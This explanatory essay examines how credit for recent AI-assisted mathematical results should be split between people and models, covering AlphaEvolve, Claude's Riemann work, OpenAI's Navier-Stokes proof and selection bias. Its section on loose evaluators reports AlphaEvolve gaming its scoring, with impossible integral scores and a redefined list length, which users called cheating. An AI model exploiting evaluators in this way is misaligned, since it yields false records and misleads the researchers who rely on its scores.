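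These results don't show that computers now multiply matrices faster. According to the MaplePrimes post, AlphaEvolve's version needed 1,264 additions before any simplification, compared with 318 for the equivalent form of Strassen's method. By September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) had reduced the operations other than the 48 multiplications to 204, but it reports no improvement in measured running time. The advantage appears only as matrices get very large. The work grows roughly as n^2.807 with Strassen's method and n^2.793 with 48 multiplications.

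Epoch AI lists the search for 47 as an open problem, and reports that few people believe 48 is the minimum.

### Gains inside Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own software and hardware, where a small improvement is worth a lot of money. The company's announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), lists several results:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and had been in use for over a year.
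- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one important routine 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1%.
- Low-level changes sped up FlashAttention, another routine used in language models, by up to 32.5%.
- A rewrite removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming chip.

These claims are in some ways easier to assess than mathematical ones, because an idea only has to improve on what Google was using, even if someone has had it before. Engineers chose the targets, and the performance measures came from the business. According to the announcement, AlphaEvolve reduced the work of optimizing such routines from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Someone still had to set up those experiments, and the new circuit had to pass separate tests to confirm that it still computed the right answers.

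### What expert hints changed in 67 problems

In the AlphaEvolve paper, the system matched the best-known construction on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, gives a better idea of where the human contribution mattered. The team, which included Terence Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported every problem it tried, even those it tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best-known result in most cases, beat it in several, and fell short in others. Some of the results it matched were already optimal, so it could not have done better.

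The team had to express each problem as a search for an object with a high score. For most problems, this meant AlphaEvolve could look for a good example but could not prove that no better one exists.

Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, far less than the authors would expect for a conventional computer search. But they found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the particular problem used it, and that one insightful piece of advice in the prompt almost always improved the result a lot. These findings come from their experience rather than a controlled test, but they describe several cases in which they ran the same problem with and without a hint. In all three cases below, a smaller number is better.

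| Problem | Without the hint | Hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikodym sets in a finite plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime | About q² − q log q points | A set of about q² − q^1.5 points is possible | Sets of about that size |
| Difference bases: few whole numbers whose differences cover 1 to n | Failed to beat 2.6571 | Working code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction | 2.6390, a new record |
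| Overlapping n thin triangles in the least area, with one rule for every n | Worse than Uri Keich's known construction for large n | Keich's construction as a starting point | Similar rules that also work when n is not a power of 2 |

In the Nikodym case, the team's hint gave AlphaEvolve only a size to aim for, and it worked out the construction. (For every point in the plane, a Nikodym set contains a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself.) In the difference-basis case, people supplied the key mathematical idea as finished code. It would be misleading to say AlphaEvolve found the 2.6390 record alone, though the record improves on every published result from the same classical construction.

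The triangle problem also shows that the need for help can depend on the exact task. For a fixed number of triangles, AlphaEvolve beat Keich's construction within an hour or two without hints. It needed the hint only when it had to produce a readable rule for every n.

People also decided when to stop. On one problem about how a function can overlap with itself, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 by a different method. After seeing their result, the AlphaEvolve team let the system run for longer, and it found the same type of method and eventually reached 0.961. If the two researchers had not published, the team might have left the result at 0.8962.

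### Designing an evaluator

An evaluator can score solutions correctly and still give a search little help in improving them. The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and scored each arrangement by its total overlap, so that AlphaEvolve could reduce the overlap gradually. The more obvious score, the number of spheres that fit, would have rated an arrangement that almost worked no higher than one that was far off. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found room for 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Because computers round numbers, the overlap was not exactly zero, and turning the near-solution into an exact one required a separate mathematical argument.

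*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation that shows how much thought can go into designing a search. A mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in higher dimensions) as possible, but AlphaEvolve was making no progress. A developer thought the score gave it too little information. The mathematician suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but worried that a 99% solution might look nothing like a complete one. They settled on a large penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favoring complete ones. The search depended on this discussion, though a headline about the eventual result would be unlikely to mention it.

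### Loose evaluators

An evaluator also has to be hard to exploit. The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried involved an integral, the area under a curve, which their evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with very irregular ones for which the estimate was badly wrong, so its scores were impossibly high.

Here the cheating was easy to spot, because mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. A false record on a problem without a proven limit would look like a discovery. For similar problems, the team allowed only step functions, which are constant on intervals of fixed width and leave much less room for this kind of error.

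Other exploits don't involve mathematics. One participant in Bäuerle and colleagues' study found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. Another said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect similar stories from across machine learning and argue that more capable models can make the problem worse.

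Fixing a loophole and restarting the search should count as a human contribution. The people who do this have inspected the output and recognized that it was worthless, which the automated loop had failed to do, even though they haven't given the machine an idea about the answer.

### Systems that write their own evaluators

By 2026 software was doing some of the steps that the pseudocode had left to people. Bäuerle and colleagues describe an assistant that turns a short description of a problem into an evaluator, a starting program and a prompt. A second agent looks for known types of loophole, and the user can run a small test of the set-up before starting a search that may last days. Eleven mathematicians used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Some rarely write code, and one said they would have got nowhere if they had needed to write it themselves.

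The assistant spared the mathematicians most of the programming, but much less of the judgment. The first version of a set-up was often wrong or incomplete, and exploits remained common despite the second agent. The mathematicians chose the problems and decided what should count as success. They also looked at the results and restarted their experiments with changes, typically running several short ones before a long one. They could ask the developers for advice, as in the conversation about hyperplanes.

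AlphaEvolve's developers had put some of their expertise into the assistant's instructions. For example, they had learned from experience that AlphaEvolve does better on kissing numbers when it improves a time-limited search program together with the best arrangement so far than when it tries to write down the arrangement. Such lessons had once been contributions to specific runs but were now a general input, so they should count for less against a later user's results.

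Many applications still work the original way. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about computing on encrypted data, a human programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator. Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, also asks customers for a starting algorithm, a problem description and a scoring function.

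There is less evidence of machines choosing the problems. Gemini 2.5 found the difference-basis problem in a literature search, so it is one of the 67 where software made the suggestion, but people accepted it and then supplied the decisive hint. Another approach is to prepare problems for everyone in advance. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) offers unsolved problems with programs that check the answers. People still do the choosing and checking, but not for the benefit of one system, and nobody can adjust the checker to suit a particular run.

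### Questions to ask when an AI discovers an algorithm

- **What did the evaluator reward, and can outsiders run it?** A high score means little if nobody can inspect the code that produced it. It also helps if someone has checked the final answer by a separate method.
- **What was in the starting program?** The score of the starting program, if the developers report it, gives a rough idea of how far the machine had to go.
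- **Did the prompt contain a target, a technique or a known construction?** A target gives away much less than working code does.
- **How many times did people restart the search, and what did they change?** The published run may be the last of dozens, and its set-up may contain what people learned from all the others.
- **Which record did the AI beat?** The answer should include the restrictions, such as complex numbers or recursive use, and whether "faster" refers to a count of operations or to time on a real computer.
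- **Would a conventional search have done as well?** For the 4×4 matrices, Kaporin's apparently did. On another of the 67 problems, Damek Davis tried a range of standard optimization methods after AlphaEvolve had set a record, and could not improve on it.
- **Can anyone repeat it with a different system?** *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source program of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. A repetition by outsiders, with their own prompts, is a good test of how much the original team's touch mattered.

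## Who prompted the model and supplied the ideas

AlphaEvolve's users contribute most of their knowledge before a search starts. People who work with a chatbot or a team of agents can keep contributing until the run ends. When they write "we prompted the model," they can mean that they typed "keep going" or that they explained the central idea of the proof.

The most important thing about people's messages to the model is how much mathematics they contained. A rough test is whether somebody who knew nothing about the problem could have written them. If so, a simple program could have sent them too, and the result is still good evidence of what the model can do.

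### Encouragement and the zeta function

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs for which it equals 0, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. While the conjecture was open, mathematicians proved that at least a certain fraction of these zeros lie on the line. By the summer of 2026 they had raised the proven fraction to 41.6%.

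In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that each took on part of the task. The subagents ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

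The mathematics came from Claude and the published literature. The techniques Montgomery introduced in 1973 for studying the zeros assumed the Riemann hypothesis, but several authors have recently shown how to use them without that assumption. Claude combined this work with a paper Bombieri published in 2000. Claude constructed a quadratic form in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off the line contribute negative ones, then bounded the form's rank using two quantities it could calculate.

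The simplest inequality of this kind applies to a list of real numbers. If their sum S is positive and their squares add up to Q, at least S²/Q of them are positive. For the list 3, 3, 3, −1, S is 8 and Q is 28, so S²/Q is about 2.3 and at least three of the numbers are positive. One can therefore prove that many of the numbers are positive without examining any of them individually.

Sumner's messages pass the test easily. He made one decision that mattered, to continue after 650 failures, but a program that restarts a fixed number of times would have done the same. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial skepticism about making progress. That is plausible, but the company doesn't describe a comparison run without the encouragement.

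Anthropic says Sumner's input was "mostly limited" to encouragement, which leaves some room for other input. Outsiders can check this against the detailed transcripts the company published. It also published *How the two-thirds argument was found*, a history of the two runs that Claude wrote from the logs without human editing. The transcripts are better evidence, because the history is Claude's own reconstruction and nobody has independently verified the intermediate mathematics in it. After Claude found the argument, two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, validated it and wrote a shorter version.

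### Fresh chats and a misleading prompt

Kevin Barreto, who ran the systems that solved Erdős Problem #728, worked with a friend, Liam Price. Price dropped out of college and says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he obtains. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he compensates by asking a chatbot for a solution, then pasting the answer into a fresh chat to have it checked, and repeating this until the answer looks workable. The fresh chat doesn't include the reasoning that led to the draft, so the model can judge only the written argument.

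The pair also learned to mislead GPT-5.2 by presenting problems as easier than they were, because it made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto called this "gaslighting". It served much the same purpose as Sumner's encouragement, and both probably helped because models are trained on human writing, which often describes famous open problems as out of reach.

Neither technique required insight into a particular problem, and Price and Barreto used them on whole batches of problems. Ernest Ryu, by contrast, needed his expertise in optimization to pick out the sound parts of ChatGPT's failed proofs. Price still needed experts to check the results, and Barreto helped him find willing mathematicians.

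Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots had produced most of the new results before OpenAI's much bigger one in May 2026. For this class of problem, skill in handling the model seems to have mattered more than mathematical knowledge.

### Programs that do the checking

A program can run Price's loop. In July 2025 Yichen Huang and Lin Yang wrote such a program for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that had done badly in MathArena's test on that year's olympiad. Like Aletheia, the program cycles through drafting, checking and revising. At each check, it prompts the model to act as a strict grader and list the errors, and it accepts only solutions that pass several checks in a row. With this program, the model solved five of the six problems.

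The first version of their paper included one-line hints for two of the problems, suggesting induction for one and coordinate geometry for the other. Those two solutions are slightly weaker evidence than the other three, because somebody who knew nothing about the problems would not have known which method to suggest for which. The difference is only slight because any trained contestant would think of these methods early, and a program could try every standard method in turn.

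The benefit of a scaffold is harder to measure on research problems. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini Deep Think, without Aletheia's scaffold, on the 13 Erdős problems for which Aletheia had answered the intended question. Deep Think solved eight of them.

The comparison is biased in the scaffold's favor, so it doesn't show that the scaffold deserves credit for the other five. The team chose the 13 because Aletheia had solved them, so the test left out any problem that Deep Think could solve and Aletheia had missed. Luck also plays a part, since Aletheia might not solve all 13 a second time. However, the scaffold also rejects bad answers, which a count of solved problems doesn't measure. A model that mixes eight correct proofs with hundreds of wrong ones leaves a great deal of work for human checkers.

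### Directing 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official statement has four versions. Versions A and B say that smooth flows stay smooth, while C and D say blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

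On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* attributes it to "10,000 autonomous AI agents under their direction", where "their" refers to OpenAI's mathematicians. Both "autonomous" and "under their direction" fairly describe the process set out in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), though the first suggests less human involvement and the second more.

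The researchers ran a new internal model on every open Millennium problem, giving different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents. They added some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents found a blowup for Euler in about 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to consolidate each group's most useful insights and share them with the others. Partway through, they also replaced the model with a further-trained version. The successful group, which had received a summary of the other groups' insights, reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

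Most of what the researchers did was management. They passed around insights that came from the agents, and a program could plausibly have decided where to move agents and when to share their results. Giving the agents the Euler equations was a slightly larger contribution, because a specialist would recognize them as a natural step towards Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI says that Euler was one of several easier problems and that the agents' success with it was a surprise, so the researchers do not seem to have planned it as a route to the proof.

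The effort also shows how computing power can replace expert guidance, since a team that can afford to explore every version of a problem at once has less need for someone who knows which one to try. The agents generated about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million, and the 31 million tokens of Anthropic's zeta-function run would cost about $1,550.

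### Where the Navier–Stokes ideas came from

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge for most of a year. It was a personal collaboration, although Alpöge works for Anthropic. They used Claude and Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. When Buckmaster learned what OpenAI had done, he published a long complaint. Together with OpenAI's post, it gives the following timeline:

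- **Before 2026:** Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spend several years developing ways to construct blowups with an outside force. Their forces are rough rather than smooth, so the results do not settle the prize problem.
- **15 August 2026:** Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, and another for the related Boussinesq equations. They finish checking the proof in Lean on 22 August.
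- **28 August:** OpenAI starts training its new internal model.
- **1 September:** OpenAI hears a rumor that somebody has solved two Millennium problems, and starts its own effort.
- **3 September:** Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI. He says that he and Alpöge have results they will publish shortly, but that the rumors are confused about which problem they solved. The mathematician asks for details so that the two sides can avoid competing.
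- **5 September:** OpenAI's agents find their Navier–Stokes proof.
- **6 September:** OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and tells Buckmaster about it.
- **8 September:** OpenAI publishes. Buckmaster and Alpöge have by now rushed out their own results in a form that Buckmaster apologizes for.

The ideas could have come from three places, and they would have different implications for the milestone claim.

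Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed the published strategy. Buckmaster is emphatic that neither he nor a language model originated it, and says that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so this work was available to them as general source material. If they used it, the proof should cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work extended the strategy from rough forces to smooth ones. If that extension reached OpenAI's model or its researchers, the agents started much closer to the goal than the company's account implies. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it says it cannot rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it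 considers this unlikely.

The agents' own work is what remains after subtracting the human contribution. OpenAI says the two sides' proofs differ significantly, and that even their Euler results differ, since its agents produced a blowup with no outside force.

| Question | OpenAI | Buckmaster |
|---|---|---|
| Did the effort begin after news of the pair's work had spread? | Yes, after a rumor that it only later connected with them | Yes |
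| Did people organize the search? | Yes, and it has published the main steps | Yes, although OpenAI at first told Alpöge there was "very little human input" |
| Did anyone at OpenAI read the unpublished work? | No | Does not know, and says he is accusing nobody |
| Could the pair's Codex sessions have influenced the model through training? | Unlikely, but cannot rule it out | Asked, and got no answer |
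| Does the use of an outside force suggest borrowing? | The agents worked on all four official versions | It was "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else was taking that route |

The last row is the only argument from the mathematics itself, and it is weaker than it looks. Buckmaster thought a model would be unlikely to arrive at the forced version within days from the problem statement alone. But the official statement includes forced versions, C and D, and OpenAI assigned agents to them from the start. The Euler result also counts somewhat against borrowing, because the agents solved the unforced version, while a model that had absorbed the pair's drafts might be expected to reproduce their forced one. Neither point rules out a subtler influence, such as a technique useful for both versions.

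But Buckmaster was right about the human input. He says OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement, and that he didn't learn about the team, the easier problems and the enormous amount of computing until the calls on 6 September. OpenAI's post two days later confirms all three. Someone who heard only the first description would have greatly underestimated how much people had organized.

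The rumor also helped in a way. OpenAI took it as a sign that current AI could solve a Millennium problem, and committed a great deal of computing power to trying. The rumor that Navier–Stokes had been solved was false, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem instead. But it seems to have affected OpenAI's researchers roughly as Barreto's misleading prompts affected GPT-5.2. Willison worries that any hint of an unpublished solution may now lead somebody to spend millions trying to solve the problem first.

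The two sides also disagree about the offers of credit. OpenAI says it proposed releasing the results at the same time and recognizing the pair's priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI did not want Alpöge as an author, and that one proposal was for Buckmaster alone to write the paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He had not yet seen the proof when he received this offer, which he declined.

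Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. A denial can't settle whether the model was trained on the drafts, because OpenAI's researchers may not know everything in the training data. OpenAI would have to establish whether the data included the drafts or anything derived from them. Independent specialists could also compare the two sets of proofs for shared steps that do not appear in the published literature. If they found none, the claim of borrowing would be very weak. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies the practical problem for researchers, which is whether they can safely use a company's tools for unpublished work.

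### The complaint about OpenAI's August results

Liu records a complaint that had raised a similar question a month earlier. Researchers suspected that Astra, an OpenAI model then unreleased, had drawn on their unpublished work for its ten results of 1 August 2026, which included solutions to three Erdős problems.

The Navier–Stokes case is better documented, with dated emails, a known start date and an admission from OpenAI about what it cannot rule out. For the August results, the public evidence is little more than the researchers' suspicion. That is enough to justify asking OpenAI about its training data, but not to reduce the model's credit by any particular amount. Two groups working from the same literature can easily have the same idea independently.

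The papers' bylines don't show who wrote the prompts. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI listed itself as the sole author of all ten results. When the magazine asked about another paper with the same byline, a spokesperson said it was the work of everyone at the company. Readers therefore don't know whom to ask where an idea came from.

### Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof

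Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, the same day he and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. He released the proof as Lean code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day. The short note he released with it is the main evidence of who did what.

*Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that, as a student, he secretly planned to attack the problem decades later and tried to become familiar with every tool that might be relevant. When the time came, he set himself and Claude to work on combining "two quite different ideas", both present in a simpler, toy version of the problem. He then guided the work to the right situation for the real problem, one analogous to the toy version. After that, by his account, Claude far outpaced him.

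He gives one example of Claude's contributions, reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It builds on Sergei Stepanov's method for an already proved version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which polynomials with coefficients in a finite number system take the place of whole numbers. Proving that version comes down to counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov constructed an auxiliary function that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then N × m ≤ D, so N is at most D/m. For a given D, a larger m therefore gives a tighter limit on the number of solutions.

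Mathematicians check that a zero repeats by taking derivatives, but nobody knows a natural way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge writes that the new proof imitates the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He says Claude suggested the length of the chain, proposing √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X. Apart from logarithmic factors, √X is the size of the error that the Riemann hypothesis allows in that count, which may be why Alpöge asks what else the length could have been. He writes that there were tens of such moments.

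So Alpöge chose the target, the ideas to combine and the setting for combining them, while Claude supplied many of the steps that made the combination work. His messages clearly fail the test that Sumner's passed, because hardly anyone else could have written them.

One of the two ideas may have come from another AI model. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a result on the "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The result's place in the timeline suggests that it supplied the idea. If so, Alpöge's contribution was partly to see what OpenAI's model had made possible.

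For now, other mathematicians can't do much to confirm this division of labor. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's sketch of the argument reads as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so his praise for Claude benefits his employer, though it also takes away some of his own credit as a mathematician.

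### Could Claude have done it alone?

Two days after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected to people who thought AI had solved the problem by itself. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that the proof required extensive guidance from Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician. As far as Marcus can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. He quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

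Marcus is right that AI did not do it alone, as Alpöge's own note shows. But to show that AI *could not* have done it alone, one would need to know what Claude does without the guidance. Szegedy's remark about the right life choices doesn't help much either, since those might include learning number theory or simply joining a company with a very strong unreleased model. Marcus also describes a collaboration lasting months. That fits Alpöge's remark about recent months of work with Claude, but the timeline for this proof covers about six weeks.

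Marcus also points to the proof's reliance on Lean and on Mathlib, which many people spent years building. This is a reasonable argument against expecting the same success in medicine or business, where nothing comparable exists. It is less relevant to Alpöge's role, because Lean and Mathlib are general resources that would have been available to Claude without him.

Other commentators weigh the human contribution differently. Quanta Magazine partly agrees with Marcus, saying that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model and treats it as part of that autumn's wave of AI results. Patient prompting is easy to automate, as Sumner's messages suggest, but judicious prompting may not be.

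The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage is the least certain. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the best person at getting new theorems out of AI, but does not know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power, though he guesses it is some of both. He first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an endless library and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, he agreed that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted that he did not know how to judge the achievement.

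There is some evidence on each side. Alpöge's record with Buckmaster suggests real skill, since they obtained their Euler result partly with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not exclusive to Anthropic's employees. Sumner's run in August was close to the experiment Marcus describes. Sumner more or less typed "Solve Riemann", and Claude failed to solve it. This supports Marcus only weakly, because the run took place about three months earlier and the model may well have improved since. The Manin constant proof also showed that a model that needs guidance in a chat window may need none inside a scaffold.

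The easiest way to make progress would be to read the full transcripts of Alpöge's work with Claude. They would show who first suggested each important idea, how many of Alpöge's suggestions Claude rejected or improved, and how often he helped when it got stuck. They might also show that Claude had proposed the same combination earlier and that Alpöge recognized its value, which would be a different kind of contribution. But they can't show what would have happened without him.

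For that, somebody would have to run the model again with different amounts of help:

| What the model receives | What a proof would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis | Marcus is wrong about this model, and Alpöge mainly saved time or computing |
| The statement and a suggestion to adapt Stepanov's method | The model needed a direction, but one that many number theorists could have given |
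| The two ideas that Alpöge combined | His choice of ideas was enough, and the model could find the setting itself |
| The two ideas and the setting | The model could do the rest without further guidance |

The test would have to use the version of Claude that Alpöge used, with no access to anything published since the proof, so that the model couldn't look up the answer. The test would also need several attempts at each level and at least as much computing power as the original work. A single failure with the bare statement would mean little, because Claude tried 650 ideas in August before it found anything useful.

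Giving other strong number theorists the same model and problems of similar difficulty would help answer Persiflage's question. If many of them did about as well as Alpöge, the model would deserve most of the credit. If the others failed, his judgment would look much more important. Anthropic is in the best position to arrange either test because it controls the model. It has already published detailed transcripts once, for the zeta-function run.

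## Which problems were tried and which results were reported

Full transcripts of Alpöge's work with Claude would show how he and the model reached one proof, but not the problems on which other people using similar models made no progress. Without a record of those failures, a reader can't tell how often a system solves problems like the one it solved.

People choose problems that look likely to be solved, keep the best of many outputs, and announce the successes. Mathematicians did all of this long before AI, and it needn't be dishonest, but this selection usually makes a system look more capable than it is.

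### Choosing problems that will yield

Two tests of the same model show how much the choice of problems matters. In *OEIS Open* (2026), Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a set of 100 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, with a budget of $200 for each. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave the same model $300 for each of 68 Erdős conjectures that Bloom had picked for their difficulty and interest, and it resolved none. Both tests required proofs in Lean. A report could cite either result accurately and still mislead readers about how often the model settles open conjectures.

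The choice of problem is harder to spot when there is only one. Feng and colleagues describe a paper on "eigenweights", certain constants in arithmetic geometry, for which Aletheia produced all the mathematics without human intervention. The project began with a special case in an internal benchmark. No model could solve it at first, but the researchers saw clear progress as they allowed more computing, and eventually a model found the answer. They gave Aletheia the general question only after that, when they had good reason to think it was within reach. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the paper grew out of a lucky outcome in a wider benchmarking effort, and that AI made no autonomous progress on most of the problems in that effort.

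### Keeping the best of many outputs

FunSearch reached its record cap set in only four of 140 runs, so someone who ran it once would have had about a 3% chance of seeing the record. A program picked the winner by measuring each set, and it would have picked the same one without human involvement. The other 136 runs therefore count as part of the computation the system needed, not as human help.

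Sorting outputs takes more skill when no program can score them. Feng and colleagues report that the mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo gave several models the same prompt and found only Aletheia's answer useful. That answer was a strategy rather than a proof. Lee and Seo recognized that it was promising and turned it into a rigorous argument themselves. Someone without their training could have chosen the wrong output.

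### Announcing only the successes

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of mathematics papers that used AI, contains 717 records of open problems and labels 510 of them, or 71%, as fully resolved. This rate comes from published papers, and few people write papers about failed attempts, so it doesn't measure the chance that AI solves an open problem.

Company announcements have the same weakness. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's guess about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said it had been testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". This wording indicates that the model was tested on more than one problem, but doesn't give the number.

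OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, reports new results on ten problems and estimates that the tokens for all the solutions cost about $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had reported nothing about the problems it spent money on but didn't solve. Readers need the number of problems tried to work out either the success rate or the full cost per result. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumor that the team had tried about 500 problems. The rumor is unconfirmed. If it is true, the success rate was 2%, and if each failure cost as much as a success, the whole effort cost about $100,000.

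### How a rare success becomes likely

Suppose a system has probability p of succeeding at each of n independent attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5% and somebody tries 100 problems, the chance that all of them fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one success is about 39%. If ten people each try 100 problems, the chance that at least one person succeeds is over 99%. On average, about six of the ten will solve nothing and will probably stay silent. The others can honestly report that the system solved an open problem, and a reader who hears only from them will think its success rate is much higher than 0.5%.

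Real attempts don't all have the same p. This matters little when the attempts are on different problems, because using the average p can only understate the chance of at least one success. For repeated attempts at a single problem, the formula can greatly overstate that chance. Adamczewski and Bloom report many extra attempts by GPT-6 Astra on their 68 conjectures. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, and it failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. Repetition made a clear difference only for three conjectures, which the model solved in some attempts but not in others.

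Selection can't explain every success. With enough coin tosses, somebody will get ten heads in a row without any skill, but a system with no ability to prove hard theorems has practically no chance of proving one, even in 100 attempts. One correct proof of a hard theorem, found without help, therefore shows that the system can sometimes prove such theorems, although the announcement doesn't show how often.

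### Aletheia's 700 problems

DeepMind's December 2025 survey is useful because it includes the failures. The team said it tried all 700 open problems because people tend to report only successes.

| What remained | Number | Who did the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 | Bloom's website |
| Candidate answers | 212 | Aletheia's own checker |
| Answers with a definite grade | 200 | Mathematicians |
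| Technically correct | 63 | Mathematicians, most of them not specialists, then specialists |
| Correct for the question Erdős intended | 13 | Specialists |
| New, in whole or in part | 4 | Specialists, who also consulted outside experts |

Aletheia's checker reduced the number of answers people had to read from 700 to 212. The first human readers were mostly working outside their own fields and trying to narrow down the answers quickly. Feng and colleagues concede that this may have made the readers' judgments noisier, so the readers could have rejected a good answer. The specialists also corrected minor inaccuracies in some of the solutions.

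Two of the four new results (#652 and #1051) settled the whole problem, and the other two (#654 and #1040) each settled one of several questions. The other nine problems already had a published solution. Some counts give five new results. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier split of the 13 into five new and eight known, and the text of the DeepMind paper still lists #935 as new. The DeepMind paper's table puts #935 with the problems for which people later found a published solution.

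The rates depend heavily on the denominator:

- 63 of 200 graded answers were technically correct, or 31.5%.
- 13 of 200 answered the intended question, or 6.5%.
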